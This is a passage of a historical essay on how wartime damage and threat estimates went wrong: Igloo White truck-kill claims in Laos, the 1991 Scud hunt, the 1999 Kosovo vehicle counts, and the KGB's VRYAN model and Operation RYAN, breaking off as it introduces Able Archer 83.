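The operations room sent the officer's estimate to an airborne command post. The convoy's speed was also used to predict when it would reach a stretch of road where aircraft could attack it. If the command post had an aircraft to spare, it sent a forward air controller, a pilot who looked for targets and directed strikes against them. If he found the trucks, bombers attacked, and the aircrews reported how many they thought they had destroyed or damaged.

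### What the computer could not tell

In 1968 the computer sorted and printed the signals but did very little to interpret them. The lieutenant had to decide whether trucks, thunder, gunfire, animals or a faulty sensor had produced the numbers. He seldom learned whether he had been right, and every officer in this job whom Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback from the pilots.

His estimates also depended on knowing where the sensors had landed. If one of the two sensors in the example was 300 metres from its plotted position, the real distance between them was 550 or 1,150 metres, and the convoy was moving at 11 or 23 kilometres an hour. The Navy aircraft that dropped many of the first sensors missed by an average of 262 to 715 metres along their line of flight, depending on the two-week period. Analysts used photographs of each drop to correct the map, but the general in charge of the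 centre still considered accurate delivery its most pressing problem. By March 23, 1968, aircraft had dropped 886 sensors in the truck-hunting area, but only 177 were still working.

The original design included a way to check the results of a strike. A final string of sensors, beyond where the bombs fell, would count the trucks that came out. The check was imperfect, because if five trucks went in and three came out, the other two might have burned or might have pulled off under the trees. But it did not depend on what the aircrews thought they had hit. In practice, problems with terrain and delivery often forced the planners to change the layout, and they came to rely on single strings.

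The equipment had improved by the dry season of 1970–71. The network had more than 800 seismic and acoustic sensors, and longer strings of them gave better estimates of a convoy's average speed and showed when it had turned off onto an unknown road. Under a procedure called Commando Bolt, jets used radio navigation to bomb a calculated position at night without seeing the trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft covered the whole zone with area weapons. Major General Alton Slay was in charge of operations at Seventh Air Force, the command in Saigon that ran these campaigns. He doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck", according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history.

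### Trucks detected and trucks claimed

The number of trucks that sensors detected is easily confused with the number that aircrews claimed. Between December 1, 1967, and March 24, 1968, Nakhon Phanom reported 3,964 suspected truck movements. Controllers confirmed 446 of them, or 11 percent, and aircraft attacked 370.

Most of the other reports could still have been correct. In January alone, 1,114 went unconfirmed. In 328 of those cases, aircraft were already attacking something in the area, and in 293 the weather was bad or no controller was free. In another 374, nobody saw any trucks, which could mean that the officer was wrong or that trees hid them. The reports also weren't a count of separate trucks, since a truck that passed several sensor strings in a night could appear in several reports.

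The claims of trucks destroyed came from aircrews, many of whom had found their targets without help from Igloo White. The most successful truck hunter, the AC-130, was a transport aircraft converted into a gunship. It received some reports from Nakhon Phanom, but it mostly used its own infrared sensor, low-light television and a device that could detect a truck's engine from ten miles away. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the published totals do not show how many of the claimed trucks the ground sensors had identified. A high number of claimed kills is therefore weak evidence that the sensors worked, and frequent sensor detections do not confirm the claims. Gatlin had already warned against judging the system by truck kills, because a controller and a sensor often detected the same trucks at the same time.

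### Twenty thousand trucks in one dry season

Trucks used the Trail mainly from November to May, when the roads were dry. Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69 and 10,000 in the next. It claimed 20,926 for Commando Hunt V, the campaign that ran from October 10, 1970, to April 30, 1971.

When the campaign ended, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time, with 50 to 60 percent of them on the road each night. Claimed hits averaged 103 trucks a night over 203 nights, or about one in every 16 to 20 on the road. At that rate, American aircraft would have hit the equivalent of the whole fleet every 33 days, or about six times in the season.

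This is possible. The total combines destroyed and damaged trucks, so one that mechanics repaired and sent out again could count twice. The estimate of 3,375 also came partly from the sensors, and trucks on undiscovered roads would have made it too low. But North Vietnam would have needed a great many replacements. CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) estimates that the country imported 5,900 trucks in 1970 and, on preliminary figures, 4,000 in 1971. It puts the national fleet at 18,000 to 23,000. In calendar 1971, Seventh Air Force reported 17,757 trucks destroyed and 7,327 damaged, which together exceed even the high estimate of the fleet.

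Crews classed trucks as destroyed or damaged mainly by what they saw from the air, usually at night and often under fire. Seventh Air Force later adopted new criteria that cut the Commando Hunt V total by 1,500 trucks, or about 7 percent, but the new total was still nearly six times the estimated fleet. Counting wrecks on the ground would have been a much better check, as it was after the air campaigns of 1991 and 1999. But the Americans did not control the roads and could not even map them all, and Nalty finds that their analysts had little more than tabulations of explosions to verify the damage.

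Other details of the season also cast doubt on the claims. The claims doubled even though Lam Son 719, a South Vietnamese invasion of Laos, drew away much of the air effort in February and March. During the invasion, more than half the combat flights over southern Laos supported it, and only 20 percent went to the usual targets on the Trail. One squadron of B-57G bombers got credit for 2,103 trucks, yet Slay called the aircraft a "disaster". Part of the increase was probably real, because there were more gunships over the roads and they had become deadlier.

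### How much to take off

Officials in Washington did not take the claims at face value. The CIA memorandum uses a formula that allowed for repairs and for errors by pilots:

effective losses = 0.75 × trucks reported destroyed + 0.25 × trucks reported damaged

For 1971, this reduces 25,084 claims to 15,150, a cut of 40 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency arbitrarily discounted 75 percent of pilots' claims. The formula in the memorandum kept 75 percent of the trucks reported destroyed, though the magazine may be referring to a different formula. Staff members of a Senate subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, reduced the claims by about 30 percent.

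The CIA suspected that even its reduced figures were too high. Its estimates for 1965 to 1971 do not add up:

| | Trucks |
|---|---|
| Fleet in the early years of the war | 10,000–12,000 |
| Imports, 1965–71 | + 36,400 |
| Effective losses, 1965–71 | − 47,600 |
| Fleet that should have remained | fewer than 1,000 |
| Fleet the CIA estimated in February 1972 | 18,000–23,000 |

If the figures for the fleet and imports are right, North Vietnam lost 23,400 to 30,400 trucks from all causes, including accidents and wear. That is roughly half the 54,319 that Seventh Air Force reported destroyed over the same years, a total that excludes trucks it reported damaged. The memorandum acknowledges that the import figures might instead be too low, but American intelligence would have had to miss 17,000 to 24,000 imported trucks for the effective losses to be correct.

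The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims. He finds that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matches the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos, which he thinks shows only that the claims are not absurd. The CIA figures for 1969 fit his argument, with 6,868 trucks reported destroyed and about 6,800 imported. The figures for 1971 fit badly, with 17,757 reported destroyed by the Air Force and a preliminary CIA count of 4,000 imported. The CIA expected the import count to rise, and Nalty reports that Hanoi ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had acquired from every country in 1970. That would be about 6,000 trucks, so imports from other countries would have had to be very large to close the gap.

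The size of the fleet also counts against Mark's argument. If imports had only replaced losses, the fleet should have stayed about the same size, but the CIA thought it had doubled. In October 1971, a few months after the season with the highest claims, about 6,000 trucks were in storage parks in northern North Vietnam, more than analysts had ever seen there. Floods that year may have kept some of them from moving south.

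General William Momyer, who had commanded Seventh Air Force until 1968, firmly believed in the campaign and considered Commando Hunt V the best so far. Even he rejected its truck total, noting that claims had at times been twice the enemy's whole inventory. The exaggeration evidently fooled few people who knew the subject. As with the body count, they could believe that losses were rising without accepting the totals, and the CIA had no doubt that truck losses were rising substantially.

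### Recorded engines and buckets of urine

Some stories about how the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors have much better evidence than others. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu of the North Vietnamese army said his side could tell a sensor drop from an attack because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers could then search the area and destroy the sensors or avoid them. The sensors picked up some of these searches. On a tape that the Air Force played for a Senate committee, men chop down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches, and the tree falls on them. On another recording, a sergeant tells a soldier to fetch a sensor's parachute because he wants his girlfriend to make a dress from it.

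These recordings show that the North Vietnamese found sensors, but not that they deceived the people listening. Nalty says only that the enemy could "perhaps" have used recorded truck noise. A loudspeaker in one place might have worked against the microphones used to find truck parks. It would not easily have imitated a convoy, because the officer at Nakhon Phanom looked for sensors that activated one after another along a road.

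According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese also herded animals along the roads and hung buckets of urine in trees to confuse the sensors, but the article gives no source for either story. Animals did set off sensors, and Gatlin lists them among the causes of false alarms. But a herd at walking pace would pass through a string of sensors at about 4 kilometres an hour, which should have made an officer looking for trucks suspicious. Urine could have confused only the chemical "people sniffer", a less common device, and not the seismic or acoustic sensors. A successful decoy would have raised the number of detections, but it would have raised the number of claimed kills only if a crew then reported hitting trucks that weren't there.

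### What the campaign cost each side

Aircraft attacked trucks to stop the supplies they carried. Seventh Air Force initially reported that 60,158 tons entered Laos during Commando Hunt V and that only 11.7 percent got through, because aircraft had destroyed the rest or forced the enemy to use it on the way. Momyer later estimated that about a quarter got through. Thomas Thayer, whose Pentagon office had also analysed the ground war, thought that more than two-thirds had reached the battlefield over the whole campaign. Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, believed that air power could impede no more than 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics. These estimates cover different periods, but they differ far too much for that to be the only reason.

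The better argument for the campaign rests on the burden it placed on North Vietnam, not on truck counts. The North needed thousands of soldiers and labourers to build, repair and camouflage the roads, and it had about 650 antiaircraft guns along the Trail at the end of Commando Hunt V. Its drivers travelled mostly at night and hid by day. Bombing killed many people and made others desert. Thayer, who was no enthusiast, thought the air strikes had probably limited how much fighting the communists could sustain in the South, although the limit was high because they needed few supplies.

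Momyer took it as proof that interdiction had worked when the enemy launched no major offensive in the spring of 1971, even though American troops were leaving. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former Seventh Air Force analyst, argued that the amount of cargo getting through had fallen sharply in the last two dry seasons. He suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in March 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon have been too low for an offensive. This is possible, but if both a quiet year and an invasion count as evidence that interdiction worked, it is hard to say what would have counted against it. Gilster also recognized that Hanoi could decide how much to fight. It could wait while supplies built up, or avoid battle to reduce its losses.

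The United States spent $1.68 billion on surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers, and another $450 million on laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. Nalty gives running costs of about $200 million a year in one chapter, which would be about $1 billion over five years, but a total of at least $2 billion in another. Seventh Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, so the initial investment alone comes to about $46,000 per truck, even if every claim is true. The enemy also shot down more than 150 aircraft in those seasons. North Vietnam's allies, mainly the Soviet Union and China, supplied the trucks, and the CIA found no sign that they had ever refused a request for more.

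### The tanks of 1972

On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam began the Easter Offensive, attacking across the demilitarized zone and from bases along the Trail. Tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the Trail undetected. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked his analysts how they had missed so many tanks, trucks, guns and supplies.

C. V. Sturdevant, one of those analysts, answered in May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He thought the mistake was to assume that the sensors covered the road network adequately, when they covered only the known roads that trucks could use. Much of the equipment had probably come at least part of the way by roads that nobody had found. He thought the sensors themselves could have detected the build-up if there had been many more of them on the right roads.

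Officials had argued for years about the truck kills, but they seem to have questioned the traffic estimates less until the invasion showed they were wrong. Those estimates could be wrong even if nobody exaggerated. A convoy on an unknown road did not appear on the printout, and an officer at Nakhon Phanom could not tell this from a night without traffic.

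## Damage claims in the 1991 Scud hunt and the 1999 Kosovo air war

The Americans could not count wrecked trucks on the ground in Laos, but inspectors could look for wrecks after the 1991 war against Iraq and the 1999 war over Kosovo. Both times they found far fewer than pilots and their superiors had claimed. The inspectors' counts could be too low, however, because an army can tow away a damaged vehicle and repair it.

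### From a bomb to a confirmed kill

Battle damage assessment, the estimate of what an attack destroyed, starts with the pilot. Suppose he sees what looks like a tank at the edge of a wood and bombs it from 15,000 feet. A camera in his aircraft films the target until the explosion hides it, and after landing he files a mission report claiming one tank. Analysts then look for other evidence, such as satellite or drone photographs from before and after the attack. Finally, someone decides whether the evidence is strong enough to add the tank to the total. In 1991 American rules required cockpit video or other imagery to support a pilot's claim, according to Rebecca Grant, a former Air Force consultant, in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000).

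The video often doesn't show clearly what the bomb hit. A self-propelled gun, which is artillery mounted on a tracked vehicle, looks like a tank from the air, and in the Iraqi desert a fuel truck could pass for a missile launcher. A good decoy is worse, because it may look like a tank to the pilot, in the video and in the satellite photograph. Another pilot may also bomb the wreck of a tank the next day, and analysts will count two tanks unless they notice that both reports describe the same place.

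Other errors make the total too low. A tank with a ruined engine can look intact in a photograph, and some vehicles burn without anybody filming them. Stricter rules of evidence exclude real hits like these along with false ones.

### Hunting missile launchers in the desert

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force its army out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were too inaccurate to have much military value, but coalition leaders feared that Israel would strike back and that the Arab states would then leave the coalition.

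Iraq launched its Scuds from trucks that were hard to find. According to Rosenau's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), Iraqi crews hid the trucks in gullies and under highway bridges, put out realistic decoys, and had cut the time they needed for a launch from as much as 90 minutes to less than 30. Coalition aircraft waited overhead for a missile launch to reveal a truck's position. Aircrews sighted mobile launchers on 42 occasions, but they could pick out the target well enough to release weapons on only eight of them.

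Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* points out that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing, so an aircraft might have to search 78 square miles. British and American special forces also hunted for launchers on the ground. When a British team found a target, an air strike took 50 minutes or more to arrive, and at the same speed a launcher could have covered 25 miles by then.

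According to common accounts of the war, the coalition claimed to have destroyed about 100 mobile launchers. Iraq may not have had that many. At the start of the war, American intelligence estimated that it had 36, which was too low according to a later Pentagon study. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* says Iraq had up to 50 Soviet-made launchers and dozens of Iraqi-made ones.

The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a five-volume study directed by Eliot Cohen, did not accept the claims. Its summary report, quoted by Rosenau, states that the coalition may have destroyed a few launchers, but finds "no indisputable proof" that aircraft had hit launchers instead of decoys, trucks or similar objects. That finding covers only aircraft, so it leaves open whether British teams, who also fired their own missiles at launchers, destroyed any. United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence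 that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or something similar. One account of the inspectors' findings gives the number of mobile launchers Iraq still had as 19 and another as ten, perhaps because the higher figure includes components.

### Did the hunt reduce the launches?

After the claims were discredited, defenders of the special forces argued that the hunt had kept Iraqi crews from firing. Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. At the first week's rate, it would have fired about 170 in those 36 days. A crew that must keep changing hiding places will probably fire less often. The Defense Intelligence Agency also thought the hunt had made it harder for Iraq to fire many missiles at once, which could have overwhelmed the Patriot defenses.

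Rosenau doubts that the special forces caused the drop. They searched only western Iraq, where crews fired at Israel. After the first week, crews in the south fired at the Arab states at about the same rate, although no special forces were looking for them. Launches also rose again in the last week of the war, which suggests that the Iraqis had adapted.

Aircraft patrolled over both regions, so this comparison does not rule out that the patrols reduced launches. Iraq may also have planned a heavy opening salvo, or held missiles back for later, since the inspectors found 62 complete missiles after the war. The hunt may well have prevented some launches, but the number cannot be determined from the launch figures.

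The number of launchers destroyed had little influence on the decision to keep hunting. On January 20 General Schwarzkopf, the coalition's American commander, told reporters there was little point in sending men into such a large area to find "nine, maybe ten trucks". Defense Secretary Dick Cheney sent American special forces anyway, after Israel proposed its own operations in western Iraq. Rosenau thinks committing the coalition's best troops and aircraft helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war. If commanders had known they were destroying almost nothing, they would probably have searched harder, because they could not be seen to give up.

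### Four counts of the same army

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles under trees and in villages. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, reports that clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time.

On May 23, 1999, President Bill Clinton claimed that NATO had damaged or destroyed a third of the 1,100 Serb armoured vehicles believed to be in Kosovo, or about 370 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The bombing continued for more than two weeks, including its heaviest phase, but when it ended the Pentagon claimed only about 340 tanks and armoured personnel carriers.

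Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented that figure on June 10. Their slide did not specify whether NATO had destroyed the vehicles, damaged them or only attacked them. But Cohen told reporters that NATO had destroyed more than half the Yugoslav artillery in Kosovo and more than a third of the armoured vehicles.

Slightly different versions of NATO's original claim also circulated. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives 110 tanks, 210 carriers and 449 guns and mortars. A wire report, CBS News' *NATO* (1999), gives 100, 250 and 450 respectively.

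On June 16 the Yugoslav general Nebojsa Pavkovic said he had lost only 13 tanks, though The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* attributes to him a figure of seven. He had also falsely claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. In September General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, published a revised count. In May 2000 Newsweek reported a much lower count, based on a leaked draft by a team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks.

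| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 10, 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 16, 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 16, 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO and the Pentagon counted self-propelled guns as tanks, but Newsweek did not. The ground team had found 12 of these guns, so the number of tank wrecks by NATO and the Pentagon's definition is 26.

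Clark said in September that the results were not far from what NATO had believed when the war ended. He also said that NATO had never thought it had destroyed even half of the equipment in Kosovo, although Cohen had publicly claimed that more than half of the artillery was destroyed. Clark estimated that the Yugoslavs had 750 guns and mortars there, and 389 is 52 percent of that.

### What NATO counted in September

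Air Force Brigadier General John Corley led the review that produced the September figures, and 200 people worked on it for nine weeks. They started with 1,955 mission reports in which pilots claimed a hit. They validated a strike only if at least one source besides the mission report supported it, such as cockpit video, later photographs, a forward air controller or evidence found on the ground.

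To avoid counting one wreck as several kills, the reviewers also logged a claimed vehicle as a repeat if it was within two nautical miles of another strike on a vehicle. This could miss a real second hit where vehicles were close together. They identified 25 decoys among the 1,102 validated strikes. The true number may be higher, because a decoy that fooled both the pilot and the analysts would have counted as a vehicle.

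For tanks and self-propelled guns, Castle gives the full breakdown of 181 claims:

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Validated by other evidence | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

The total of 93 combines the first two rows. In the other 67 cases, an aircraft had dropped weapons on what appeared to be a valid target, and a second source supported the pilot's report. NATO called this a "successful strike", but the vehicle might have been a burned-out shell or needed only a new track. Cohen had spoken of destroyed equipment in June, so many people read the September figures as counts of destroyed equipment too.

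### Looking for wrecks

About 35 specialists, most of them American, searched Kosovo in July 1999. They traveled on foot and by helicopter to 429 places that pilots had named in their reports. The strikes had taken place about four weeks to three months earlier.

Newsweek accused the Air Force of suppressing the team's report. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), by Stephen Aubin in Air Force Magazine, answered that the report was a working draft, that the other services and Congress's audit office had access to it, and that Corley had used its findings. The team's deputy leader told Aubin that his job had been to examine the equipment that remained, not to count successful strikes. By then the Yugoslavs had taken away whatever they could use or repair. Grant adds that they had ten days to withdraw and about a hundred heavy transporters to carry tanks.

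John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that the team had found no debris in the craters and no sign that anyone had dragged vehicles away. NATO analysts had watched perhaps 90 percent of the withdrawal and identified only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin objected that the analysts could not have seen equipment that had left before the bombing ended.

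Corley and Barry also contradicted each other about whether the ground showed signs of towing. Corley said in September that scars in the earth clearly showed where the Yugoslavs had towed vehicles out. *Disjointed War* supports Barry, reporting that the team found no drag marks. It also finds that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk air attack to recover scrap. The units leaving Kosovo, it reports, looked ready to fight and had plenty of undamaged equipment.

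Almost all the wrecks were beside or near roads, where they would have been easiest to remove. The Yugoslavs therefore cannot have cleared the battlefield very thoroughly, although they may have taken only what they could repair. General Michael Jackson, the British officer who led NATO's troops into Kosovo, told a parliamentary committee that his troops had not needed to clear away hundreds of burned-out tanks.

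### How good was the second source?

Barry also attacked the evidence behind the September total. For 55 percent of the strikes it validated, NATO had only one source besides the mission report. Barry wrote that in just over four in ten of those cases, this source was a flash recorded by an infrared satellite. A flash confirms that a bomb exploded, but usually not what it hit. If Barry is right, more than a fifth of all the validated strikes depended on the pilot's identification of the target. Aubin replied that the one additional source for the 55 percent was strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not address the flashes.

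The artillery figures look weakest. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions. NATO's Joint Analysis Center estimated that at most 341 might have been real, but Corley's team validated 389. According to Barry, the ground team had left these positions out of its survey because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that they had ever contained guns.

Barry charged that Corley's team had made a case for only 77 tank kills and then reached 93 by counting 16 repeat strikes as separate kills. Aubin said the team had added 77 validated strikes to the 26 wrecks and subtracted ten duplicates. Both calculations come to 93, but Aubin's fits the breakdown of 26 wrecks and 67 other strikes that NATO had given months before the quarrel.

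He was less convincing about the weapons. He wrote that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7 percent of tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93. Barry had written that NATO used only 40 guided weapons against tanks in the whole campaign, and the two figures cannot both be right.

An arms control agreement required Yugoslavia to declare its tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery each year, which offered another check on the damage claims. Between January 1999 and January 2000, its declared holdings fell by nine tanks, 20 armoured vehicles, and 15 guns and mortars. *Disjointed War* treats these declarations cautiously, since a government can misreport its holdings or gain and lose equipment for other reasons.

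The team found the wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, but Yugoslavia declared a loss of only nine tanks and one self-propelled gun. Some of the wrecked guns may have been of types not on the declared list. The discrepancy is another reason the declarations cannot prove that NATO did almost no damage.

The 26 tank wrecks are a firm minimum for what NATO destroyed, and the 93 strikes are a reasonable but imperfect count of the tanks it attacked with some evidence of success. The number of tanks the Yugoslavs permanently lost was probably much closer to 26 than to 93. They could have removed some wrecks without leaving a trace, but 67, the difference between the two counts, would have been a lot to remove that way.

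The area around Mount Pastrik is a useful test because it was bombed heavily late in the war. Ethnic Albanian guerrillas attacked across the area, and B-52s bombed the Yugoslav forces opposing them. When a reporter asked about the results in September, Clark said area bombing did not produce the kind of video that guided weapons did, and a pilot said quite a few vehicles had burned or broken up. The survey team searched the area extensively and found no destroyed equipment or fragments.

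### What depended on the count

Clark had warned reporters in April against "battle damage bean counting". *Allied Force Chief Cites Success* (Kozaryn) reports his argument that the Yugoslav forces were hiding by day, could not move at night when aircraft were out, and were therefore "ineffective". This is a reasonable defence of air attacks that destroy little, because tanks are not shelling anyone while they are hidden.

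*Disjointed War* finds that Yugoslav forces carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing in April 1999 with little interference from NATO, and that their number in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting. Soldiers and police did not need tanks to drive people from their homes, so even a perfect count of destroyed tanks would have been a poor measure of whether NATO was protecting the Albanians.

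Clark pressed his air commanders to fly more missions against the army, which suggests he knew the attacks on it were achieving too little. Corley's team could later validate strikes on only 11 tanks, 21 carriers and 34 guns by April 30. The American strike force grew from 112 aircraft to 323 over the campaign, and the other allies' from 102 to 212. Air Force Magazine's *Victory in Kosovo* reports that as late as May 24, Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air operation, was predicting that two more months of bombing would destroy the army in Kosovo or make it flee.

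A lower count in May would probably have led Clark to ask for more aircraft, as he had after earlier poor results. It might also have strengthened the case for ground troops, and it would certainly have made Clinton's May 23 claim harder to defend. The June and September totals came too late to affect the bombing, because Yugoslavia had signed a withdrawal agreement on June 9.

After the war, Clark had political reasons to prefer the higher figures. According to Barry, he told the Air Force's commander in Europe that he could not go back to NATO's political leaders and admit a mistake after "a hasty look on the ground". Barry gave no source for the remark. Clark also had a professional reason to find out what had happened, and he had sent the survey team himself.

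The totals mattered more for planning later wars. Grant credits the losses with helping to persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in. If the losses were as small as the wrecks suggest, the attacks on power stations and other fixed targets, or diplomatic pressure, probably deserve more of the credit. She also explains that the Pentagon used simulations of air attacks on ground forces when it planned purchases of advanced weapons. A planner who counted the 93 strikes as destroyed tanks in such a simulation would have expected about three and a half times as many kills per flight as one who used the 26 wrecks.

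## VRYAN: the Soviet model of the balance of power

VRYAN was a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed in the mid-1970s to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. KGB analysts assumed that if the United States ever got far enough ahead, it might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model's name is a Russian acronym for such an attack. Nobody could check the model the way inspectors in Kosovo could check damage claims, by comparing them with wrecks on the ground.

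Most of the public details about the model come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. Its report remained top secret until 2015. Censors blacked out the words that introduce several of the main claims, so readers cannot tell who made those claims.

### A score out of 100

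Soviet officials used the term "correlation of forces" for the overall balance of military, economic and political power between two sides. In the late 1970s, according to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess this balance without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea, and the model went online in 1979.

The database held 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

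The model fixed American power at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, though they would have preferred 70. Below 40, which they considered the critical level, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Some in the KGB had expected technological progress to raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had reportedly fallen to 45.

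The score could fall without the Soviet Union getting weaker. If it stood at 60 and American power then grew by a third, it would drop to 45 with no change in Soviet power.

### How the weights decide the score

The Board did not know what the 40,000 elements were or how much each one counted. An index with only three elements is enough to show why this matters. Suppose the Soviet Union has 80 percent of American military strength, 40 percent of American economic output and 20 percent of American technological capacity. The score is a weighted average:

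score = (military weight × 80) + (economic weight × 40) + (technology weight × 20)

Three invented experts agree on all the facts but choose different weights.

| Expert | Military | Economy | Technology | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general thinking about a war next month | 70% | 20% | 10% | 66 |
| An economist thinking about a long rivalry | 30% | 35% | 35% | 45 |
| An engineer worried about future weapons | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38 |

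On the KGB's scale, the general's score means the Soviet Union is safe, while the engineer's means it is in mortal danger. The economist could lower his own score to 40 by moving ten points of weight from military strength to the other two factors, five to each. If he kept his weights, Soviet military strength would have to fall from 80 to about 63 percent of the American level to lower his score as much.

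In a database of 40,000 elements, a single weight hardly matters, but someone still has to decide how much all the economic elements together count against all the military ones, and that decision can move the score as much as it does here.

Somebody also had to choose the thresholds. To find out whether 40 was dangerous, the KGB would have needed past cases in which one nuclear power attacked another because it was so far ahead, and there were none. The nearest thing to a test was the 1950s, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and did not attack.

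### What the score could not predict

The designers reportedly chose factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Those factors may have been good measures of which country would win a long industrial war. But an American president considering a surprise attack in 1984 would have cared much less about Soviet currency reserves than about how many Soviet missiles would survive to hit American cities.

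The Board cites American simulations, meant to approximate VRYAN, in which Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required, which is still around 1,500. In September 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that a country under attack would always have enough weapons left to do unacceptable damage in return. He was writing in public and wanted to deter the Americans, so this is weak evidence of what he believed. But the General Staff had concluded in 1981 that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, according to interviews with former Soviet officials described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

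The score may well have been right about the direction of events, since the Soviet economy was doing badly and the country broke up in 1991. If so, VRYAN resembled the count of fishing boats searched off Vietnam, which may have been accurate but gave its users little of the information they wanted. The system's weakest part was its assumption that superior power would lead to an attack, which better data could not have corrected.

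### Operation RYAN

The model was supposed to show when the United States might be tempted to attack. In Operation RYAN, intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that an attack was imminent. The two are easy to confuse because Soviet documents sometimes also called the operation VRYAN, and the Board uses that name for both.

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that President Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He gave a KGB institute until November to work out what officers abroad should look for. Some of those officers felt that the short deadline led to badly thought-out instructions.

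The KGB wanted war plans and also asked about movements of money and gold on Wall Street and of jewellery and rare paintings. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles's 2020 study based on archives from across the Soviet bloc, describes a later list that included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final version, from 1986, had 292 items.

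Many of the 292 warning signs also occur in peacetime. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of occurring in any fortnight for some innocent reason, Moscow could expect about 15 of them every fortnight even with no preparations for war. A blood drive is evidence of an attack only if blood drives are more common before attacks than at other times. The designers of the revised hamlet grades had tried to estimate such probabilities by asking officers in the field, but nobody had any experience of the weeks before an American nuclear attack to draw on.

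In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. This rule could have been useful, because a long run of reports that nothing had happened would have been some evidence that no attack was coming.

In London, none of the officers who did political reporting for the operation believed that an attack was imminent, according to the Board, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. These two thought the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarming reports about Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

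Suppose an officer in London notices a blood drive. He doesn't think it's significant, but it is on his list, so he reports it. His colleague in Bonn has the same list and reports one too. An analyst in Moscow now has two reports that seem to confirm each other, without the officers' doubts. He asks both stations to look harder, and their next reports contain more signs. The Board calls the real process a self-reinforcing cycle. Moscow kept adding to its requests during the summer of 1983, and by early 1984 it had assembled 50 KGB officers in a new section to process the answers.

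Headquarters wanted evidence of danger, so its officers sent bad news, whereas pressure from above in South Vietnam had encouraged officers to send good news. The VRYAN officers could do this by selecting true but ordinary facts, without inventing anything.

### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe.

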